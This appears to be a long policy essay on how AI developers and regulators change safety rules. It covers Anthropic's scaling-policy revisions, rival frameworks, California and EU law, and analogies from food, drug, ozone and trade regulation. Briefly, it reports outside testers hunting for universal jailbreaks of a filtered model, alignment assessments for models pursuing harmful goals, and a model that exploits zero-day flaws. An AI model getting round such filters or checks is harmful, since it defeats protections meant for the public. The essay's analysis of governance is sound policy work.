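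Anthropic follows the same procedure whether it is tightening or loosening its safety policy, and the policy sets no waiting period. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it doesn't have to announce a proposal first. A safeguard that took a year to build could therefore stop being required on the day the public learns of the change.

Consultation also gives the Trust less power than a vote would, though the Trust can veto a different kind of decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report, which explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

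If a rival released a model that helps people make biological weapons, Anthropic might argue that its own model, with the same ability, would add little to the danger. The argument could be right, but every developer could make it about the others, and a company under commercial pressure will find it attractive. Requiring more people to agree makes it harder to loosen the policy this way than by the usual route. However, the board could amend the policy to remove the veto after only consulting the Trust, and the policy doesn't define a "major role".

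Version 3.2 gave the Trust more powers. The Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers help the Trust learn what the company is doing, but they do not let it block a weaker policy. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) analyzed the company's stock market listing documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust anyway.

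Some parts of the policy do favour tightening. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also says it will try not to make the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, less ambitious merely because it has failed to achieve them. But the goals are not binding, and the board can amend the ASL-3 promise like any other part of the policy, so the strength of that promise depends on how hard the policy is to amend.

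### When rivals have weaker safeguards

The RSP has always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to competitors' actions, though many readers missed this. Williams and Freund recount that the first version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version required much less, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

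Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones in certain circumstances. Version 3.4 describes two in which it would delay a model if necessary:

- Anthropic is about to develop, or has developed, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
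- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for their safety. It must then match or exceed their overall protection.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold. Separately, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any single safeguard of a rival's that works much better than its own, if matching it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Anthropic need not delay a model to do this.

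The reversal matters most when rivals' practices are unknown. The second version kept the stronger safeguards in place unless Anthropic had grounds to lower them. The third applies the stronger duty only when there is clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place. Such evidence will often be missing, because competitors keep their best models and security measures secret. If one of five rivals reveals nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic cannot easily show that all five are safe.

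OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave room to change their commitments in response to competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more generally in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

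OpenAI's conditions make it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, but the company judges whether it has met them. Clauses of this kind also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. Suppose three companies with equally dangerous models have safeguards that rate 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. The third company's carelessness could give the other two a reason to lower their safeguards towards 3. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards has the opposite effect, but it covers only measures that the company can afford. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to adopt similar promises.

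### Is it dishonourable to loosen a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from the idea of "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get a different impression.

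His broader argument is that if people treat every loosening as a broken promise, companies will protect themselves by promising less. For example, suppose a company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of building a demanding safeguard in time. The company may promise the safeguard and work hard to build it if it can later drop the promise by explaining honestly why it failed. But if failure would disgrace the company, it may promise only what it already does, and the public would lose the 70 per cent chance of a better safeguard.

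Anthropic's experience partly supports the argument. Anthropic reports that having to comply with ASL-3 pushed it to develop more accurate filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, and that ASL-3 turned out to be feasible at reasonable cost. The policy worked even though Anthropic could revise it throughout that period. However, many people inside and outside the company then believed that the pause commitment was firm, which may be why it put so much pressure on engineers. A company that everyone expects to revise its policy might feel less pressure.

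The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that people had relied on the promise. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, recommended the company to a friend or opposed stricter regulation because they believed it would stop if it could not make a model safe. They can't undo those decisions when the policy changes. On this view, Anthropic benefited from a commitment people thought was firm, then cited its caveats when the commitment became inconvenient.

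Karnofsky's argument is a stronger reason to revise promises that prove impossible to keep than promises that prove burdensome. A promise makes the most difference when the company could comply but would rather not. A careful company will adopt an easy safeguard without a promise, and promising a safeguard that nobody can build achieves nothing unless the company actually stops. If people cannot tell "we can't" from "we'd rather not", they can't rely much on a rule that excuses both. In the example, the chance of getting the safeguard might fall from 70 to 30 per cent if the company could abandon it whenever it became burdensome. This would still be better than no promise, but much worse for someone who had counted on it.

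Williams and Freund at first saw version 3.0 mainly as a retreat, but changed their minds as they studied it. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas admitting to high risks in a report while defending a release will attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the exception for competitors had made the commitment conditional from the start.

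They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the commitment openly and offer something in return, over two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the commitment and used the exception when needed, but that would have rewarded staff for arguing that each new model added little risk. They also accepted Anthropic's point that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

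Their conclusion depends on the judgment that Anthropic would not have paused. If it would have, the first option might have been better for safety, and the open retreat gave up a real safeguard. They also complained that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before every release above some level of capability. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, in effect "grading its own homework". Eleven other companies had adopted policies similar to the RSP, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything more in exchange.

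### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

The new policy faced a test within nine months. Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include AI's own contribution. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models' effective compute normally grew 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

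METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential data. It agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. In the example above, this would be a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

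On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes its explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. Counting expectations is a sensible precaution, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts, so outsiders could not check the decision.

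Reaching the threshold triggered a list of planned measures but did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The measures included ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model is pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had also promised to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the related Roadmap goal for filters against biological and chemical weapons in October, almost three months early. The policy's stricter measures, such as security against the strongest attackers, remain recommendations to the whole industry.

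On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

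In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but supported slowing it. He also proposed legislation to prevent AI systems from improving their successors too quickly. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

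The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the listing documents that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Anthropic had also loosened its safety policies, despite its early lead in publishing them. However, it decided on the delay without changing its policy, and Anthropic's (2026) policy page still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can end the delay without amending anything, and outsiders have no published standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

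Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

California's SB 53 turned part of this voluntary practice into law from January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The same rule applies whether the change tightens or loosens the framework, and the state does not have to approve it.

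A company can face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but the law does little to stop it from removing promises from that framework. A company that releases a model without a promised safeguard has broken the law, even if it later deletes the promise. But it may have complied if it deleted the promise before the release and met the law's other requirements. SB 53 may also encourage the weak first commitments that Karnofsky feared, since each ambitious promise becomes a possible violation.

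Developers can limit this risk by keeping their legal framework separate from their more ambitious plans. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, and it states in version 3.4 of its RSP that it will address legal requirements beyond the RSP in separate documents. A change to the RSP therefore does not necessarily change the framework that California enforces.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their safety frameworks at least once a year and explain in a changelog how and why they have updated them. They must also give the AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, which is voluntary but helps them show that they comply with the AI Act.

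The code also includes a version of the conditional promise that Anthropic dropped. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" in its own framework, so it could lower its standard and still proceed, but the AI Office would learn of the change within days. The Commission can also fine a developer that fails to reduce systemic risks as the Act requires, whatever its framework permits. The EU thus limits how far companies can loosen their policies, while California relies mainly on publicity.

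### The Pentagon and Anthropic's bans

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. These bans were part of its terms of use, separate from the RSP.

The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance threatened basic liberties. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

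Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. At that point Anthropic had kept both bans and was still shut out of Pentagon contracts.

Competition alone does not explain why Anthropic loosened one rule and kept the other, since a rival was ready to take its place in both cases. But the risks differed, because keeping the two bans endangered government business, while a long pause could have lost Anthropic its position among the leading developers. The bans were also easier to interpret than the RSP's thresholds, since Anthropic did not need new evaluation methods to recognize that the Pentagon had asked it to remove them.

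## What happened when other fields froze one kind of rule?

AI rules are too new to show what happens when one kind of change stays difficult for decades. Rules on food, drugs, the ozone layer and foreign investment have a longer record. In the two American cases, on cancer-causing food additives and on cannabis, officials who thought a ban had become too strict looked for a way around the slow procedure for changing it. Courts stopped them on food additives but have so far let them go ahead on cannabis.

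### A ban that better tests made stricter

In 1958 the US Congress required companies to show that a food additive was safe before they could sell it. Under the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the general requirement to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which has never meant zero risk. The clause did not let the agency accept even a small risk from an additive that causes cancer.

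The clause's wording stayed the same while chemists learned to detect much smaller traces. Suppose a kilogram of tomato paste contains five micrograms of a pesticide that causes cancer in rats. A test that can detect one part per million would miss the pesticide, but a test a thousand times as sensitive would find it, and the paste would become illegal. ACSH, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to delete the clause, argues in *Modernize the Food Safety Laws* that such advances had made zero tolerance mean literally zero.

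Livestock drugs show the mechanism most directly. Congress allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs if approved tests found no residue in the food. The FDA could not treat meat as free of residue once a test had found some, even if the risk was insignificant. Better tests could therefore only tighten the Delaney Clause, whereas a fixed compute threshold drifts in both directions.

For pesticides, the clause led to the "Delaney paradox." Mintzer and Osteen's *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food* (1997) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set residue limits for raw crops to protect public health while also considering the need for affordable food. Under the "flow-through" provision discussed in the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), approval for the raw crop also covered processed food, unless processing raised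 the concentration above the limit. The residue then counted as an additive and fell under the clause. The EPA could therefore allow a carcinogenic pesticide on fresh tomatoes but have to forbid it in tomato paste, because removing the water concentrates the residue.

Regulators softened the ban by interpreting it. According to Michigan State University, the FDA accepts an additive with traces of a carcinogenic impurity, as long as the additive itself does not cause cancer. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow pesticide residues in processed food if the cancer risk was negligible.

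The courts rejected exceptions for negligible risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court refused to let the FDA approve two dyes, although the agency estimated that the lifetime cancer risk from one of them was no more than 1 in 19 billion. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court held that the EPA could not ignore small risks either and that only Congress could change the standard.

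Four years later, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause through the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which held both raw and processed food to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* calls this a partial solution to a 40-year-old problem. The clause still covers other additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA cited it when withdrawing permission for the dye Red No. 3, although it believed that the way the dye caused cancer in male rats did not occur in humans.

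The clause restricted pesticides less than it might seem. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental group EWG, estimates that it applied to about 80 of 8,000 pesticide uses on food. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1996) thought that industry had defeated zero tolerance long before the reform. The ban probably lasted as long as it did because regulators did not apply it literally. Once a court made them do so, the burden became obvious and Congress acted fairly quickly.

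A zero-tolerance rule for AI would probably go out of date sooner than one for food. If a law banned any model that could give a bomb-maker any help at all, better testing would eventually bring almost every general-purpose model under the ban. A similar change took decades in food law, but researchers introduce new tests of AI models all the time. AI also has no equivalent of parts per million, so two laboratories that can agree on how much pesticide a tomato contains may still disagree about how much a chatbot's answer would help a criminal.

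### Quick to ban a drug, slow to release it

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 divides drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with no accepted medical use, and people may handle them only in federally approved research. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) describes the procedures for changing the schedules. To add or remove a drug, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must normally consider eight factors and go through formal rulemaking. It can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I with less fact-finding if "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", but it has no matching emergency power to take a drug out.

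The DEA used the emergency power against chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that doctors prescribe for pain. A trafficker could alter the molecule slightly and sell a drug that was not on any schedule. Prosecutors could still treat it as an "analogue" of a listed drug, but the DEA considered this less effective than scheduling it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the DEA banned the whole class, defined by chemical structure, on 6 February 2018. It had published its intention to do so 39 days earlier.

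The class contains thousands of substances, and nobody knows what many of them do. This seems to have prevented the DEA from making the ban permanent itself, because the agency would have had to assess their effects. Congress can legislate without such findings, and it extended the temporary ban several times before making it permanent in July 2025.

The permanent ban includes no quick way to release a substance that turns out to be harmless, although several rival bills would have created one. To release one, the DEA has to use its ordinary procedure or Congress has to pass another law. Congress did make it easier to get approval for research on Schedule I drugs, which could help scientists identify banned substances that are harmless or useful.

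Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. In 1972 campaigners asked the government to move it, and in 1988 a DEA judge recommended Schedule II. The agency refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1994. The latest attempt is based on a Department of Health and Human Services recommendation to move cannabis to Schedule III, where drugs have accepted medical uses.

| Change | Starting point | Result | Time |
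|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances | DEA notice, 29 December 2017 | In force on 6 February 2018 | 39 days |
| Permanent ban on the same substances | Temporary ban, 6 February 2018 | Law in July 2025 | 7 years and 5 months |
| Medical cannabis to Schedule III | Health department's advice, 29 August 2023 | Order of 23 April 2026 | Nearly 32 months |
| All cannabis to Schedule III | Health department's advice, 29 August 2023 | Undecided in early November 2026 | More than 38 months |

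The starting points differ, so the table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. But the proposal to move all cannabis, which the government published in May 2024, was still pending more than 29 months later. The emergency ban on fentanyl-related substances took 39 days from the same stage.

The change for medical cannabis avoided the slow procedure. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, was immediately moving state-licensed medical cannabis and FDA-approved cannabis products to Schedule III. He used a power to schedule drugs that treaties require the United States to control. Using that power requires neither a hearing nor the usual findings. Blanche reasoned that several schedules would satisfy the treaties, so he could choose the one closest to the health department's advice. Angell (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents'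 Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, reports that a drug-testing industry association and a pharmaceutical company challenged the policy. In September an appeals court refused to block it while the case continues.

Other cannabis remains in Schedule I, apart from a few drugs derived from it that the government had already moved. NORML, which campaigns for legalisation, reports in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that the DEA admitted only opponents of the change to hearings in the summer of 2026. The judge then suspended the proceedings to consider a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on gaps in the scheduling process. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that the parties filed their final briefs in early November. The judge still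 had to make a recommendation, which would not bind the DEA.

Hasse (2026) notes in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* that the auditors found the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. This suggests that the DEA seldom overrules scientific advice, but it doesn't measure delay, which is the main problem in the cannabis case.

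Enforcement changed while the schedule stayed the same. Nearly all states now allow medical use, and since the 2015 budget Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct their programmes. The ban still prevented cannabis businesses from claiming certain federal tax deductions, and scientists needed special approval to study a drug whose legal status depended partly on evidence of its medical value. Even now, a medical cannabis business must register with the DEA to operate lawfully under federal law. Angell (2026), in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*, reports more than 900 approvals in seven states, but also rejections in at least six states and Washington, DC.

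An AI regulator with a similar emergency power could respond quickly to a new danger. But the fentanyl case shows that such a ban can last for years without anyone establishing that everything it covers is dangerous. The risk could be greater with AI because its categories are vaguer. A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to the banned class, but there is no comparable test for whether a chatbot is "manipulative".

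Slow removal of a ban would also affect AI differently from cannabis. Cannabis in 2026 still has much the same uses as in 1970, so patients can benefit even from a very late change. An AI product that waits three years for permission may be obsolete by the time permission is granted. The permission would then help its developer only if it also covered the product's successors.

### Tightening the ozone treaty by majority vote

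The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the limits on chemicals already listed through an "adjustment", which binds every member. To add a chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires a proposal for an adjustment to reach the members at least six months before they meet. They first try to agree unanimously. If they can't, adopting the adjustment requires the support of two thirds of the countries present and voting. Originally, those countries also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest consumers a lot of power. The 1990 amendment, published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), instead required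 the two thirds to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 others vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others. If all the developing countries voted for it and all the others voted against, it would fail despite having 73 per cent of the votes. In practice, the members have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, because a country that held out could be outvoted.

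*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that an adjustment normally takes effect six months after members are officially notified. The table below shows the total time from three meetings that adopted both kinds of change.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
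| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) |

The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), adopted in London, replaced a plan to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with one to end it by 2000. In Copenhagen, the members moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had more time. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* distinguishes the Copenhagen adjustments, which bound every member, from the amendment, which extended the protocol to new chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that many companies were using instead of CFCs.

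Once HCFCs were in the treaty, the members could tighten the limits on them by adjustment. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the share of a country's 1989 CFC consumption that counts towards its HCFC limit, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. For a country that had consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFCs that year, weighted by their effect on ozone, this part of the limit fell from 31 tonnes to 28.

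The dates for amendments understate the delay, because each amendment at first applied only to the countries that had ratified it. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) records both changes from the Montreal meeting. The United States did not ratify the amendment from that meeting until 2003. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. That amendment took effect in 2019. China joined it in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

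As with the EU's list of high-risk uses, the quick procedure covers only dangers similar to those that lawmakers have already recognised.

The ozone negotiators had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and governments could count production in tonnes. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas two AI models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. The ozone layer also changed slowly enough that a nine-month adjustment was quick, but an AI company can release several models in that time.

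CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so some of the damage was already unavoidable when the controls began. Cutting production still helped, because every tonne not produced meant less CFC in the atmosphere. Cutting off supply would achieve little against a dangerous open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Trade agreements that lock in permissions

Some trade agreements contain a ratchet clause, which stops a government from reversing its own decisions to open a market. The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a country that promises to let foreigners own 30 per cent of domestic companies. If the country later decides on its own to allow 40 per cent, it cannot return to 30.

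The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a ratchet for services and investment. Each side promises, among other things, to treat the other's companies no worse than its own, but may keep existing restrictions that it lists in an annex. It may also amend a listed restriction, provided the new version conforms to the agreement at least as well as the version it replaces.

The choice of comparison makes this a ratchet. Under a standstill, which is a weaker rule, a government compares the new version with the restriction that existed when the agreement took effect. The country in the example could then go back from 40 per cent to 30. Under the ratchet it cannot go back to 35, although this would still be more open than its original promise.

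There are several ways to keep or regain the freedom to tighten:

- A second annex lists sectors and subjects in which a government may introduce new restrictions.
- General exceptions allow some measures to protect security, public order or health.
- Safety rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign companies usually don't conflict with the agreement's promises in the first place.
- Either side can leave the whole agreement with a year's notice.

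The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, delayed for Vietnam the ratchet rule that stops a country from reversing a move to a more open policy. For the first three years, Vietnam had only a standstill obligation, which barred it from becoming more restrictive than it was when the agreement took effect, so it could try a more open policy and then reverse it.

The Commission argues that the ratchet keeps an agreement up to date, because companies in one country automatically benefit from later openings in the other. It says they can also invest with less fear that a new government will shut them out. *Trade and Investment Agreements and the Threat to Public Services*, by the Canadian union NUPGE, objects that the ratchet prevents a government from undoing its predecessor's liberalisation or privatisation, and calls the resulting minimum standard irreversible. That goes too far, because there are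 exceptions and a country can leave the agreement, but leaving a trade agreement is a drastic way to change one policy.

A ratchet may also discourage the openings it is meant to protect. A health minister who would let foreign companies run clinics for a two-year trial may refuse if the trial could become permanent. Both this effect and the restrictions that ratchets prevent are hard to count, because nobody keeps a record of what governments decided not to do.

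An AI ratchet of this type would lock in permissions, whereas the proposed US ratchets for AI chips would lock in restrictions. It would also commit a government to more than a ratchet on foreign ownership does. A 40 per cent ownership limit permits the same thing every year, but permission to use AI in hiring covers more powerful systems each year, so a government that locked it in would have to allow products it had never seen.

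## What happens when a capability appears that no rule foresaw?

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it, but they are bad at predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear. This makes it hard for lawmakers to write rules for those abilities in advance, so it matters more how easily they can change the rules later.

### How predictable are new capabilities?

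Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) write in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that developers can estimate a model's training loss before training it, but can't tell from the loss which practical tasks the model will be able to do. Developers can estimate the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, because it falls smoothly as they add parameters, data and computation.

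In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score on whole answers jumps from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

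This reply is less reassuring for a regulator than for a scientist. A network attack that requires ten steps also fails if the hacker completes only nine, so steady progress on each step can still produce a sudden ability to carry out the whole attack.

Experts have also misjudged when AI would gain particular abilities. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test on which earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years.

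### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes this to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software. A developer that improves a model's programming may therefore also improve its hacking.

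Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of cyber skills into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. In one simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, whereas every other model had failed all ten.

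Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations reported severe vulnerabilities at 3.6 times their 2025 rate, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

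People had already seen AI models getting better at cyber tasks. The think tank IAPS points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. But outsiders can't easily predict a developer's decision to build a larger model, so a regulator could have expected this capability and still misjudged when it would arrive. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the trend would have reached this level of skill in about November 2026. A legislature that began an eight-month revision in March to be ready by then would have been about a month into it when Mythos Preview appeared.

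#### Who decided what?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

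Anthropic said that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety policy. Under that policy, it assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy had therefore failed to cover the capability that worried the company most, although the company could act without amending it.

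The restriction lasted nine weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers searched for a universal jailbreak for over 1,000 hours without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Selected organisations got Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking.

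| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Late April | Oppose access for about 70 more companies | White House | An objection, not a reported order |
| 9 June | Release Fable 5 with safeguards | Anthropic | No government approval needed |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Binding export control order |
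| 12 June | Cut off every customer | Anthropic | Its way of complying with the order |
| 30 June | Lift the controls | US Commerce Department | Decision under its export control powers |

In April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, citing concerns about security and computing capacity (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). California and the EU already had rules for the largest models, but Anthropic attributed its April decision to limit access to the model's capabilities, not those laws. A less cautious company with the same model might have released it, and US officials would then have had to find a legal power to stop it.

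### How far can a capability move during a revision?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each model proposed experiments on eight research problems, and the same coding agent ran them. The study then compared the computation each model needed with what the best human expert had needed to reach the same score. For example, a model that took 20 hours on one chip would be twice as efficient as an expert who took 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

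This measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computation they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The table applies both rates to periods from earlier cases.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in efficiency | Growth in final results |
|---|---|---|---|
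| Allowing H200 exports after Trump's decision | 38 days | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
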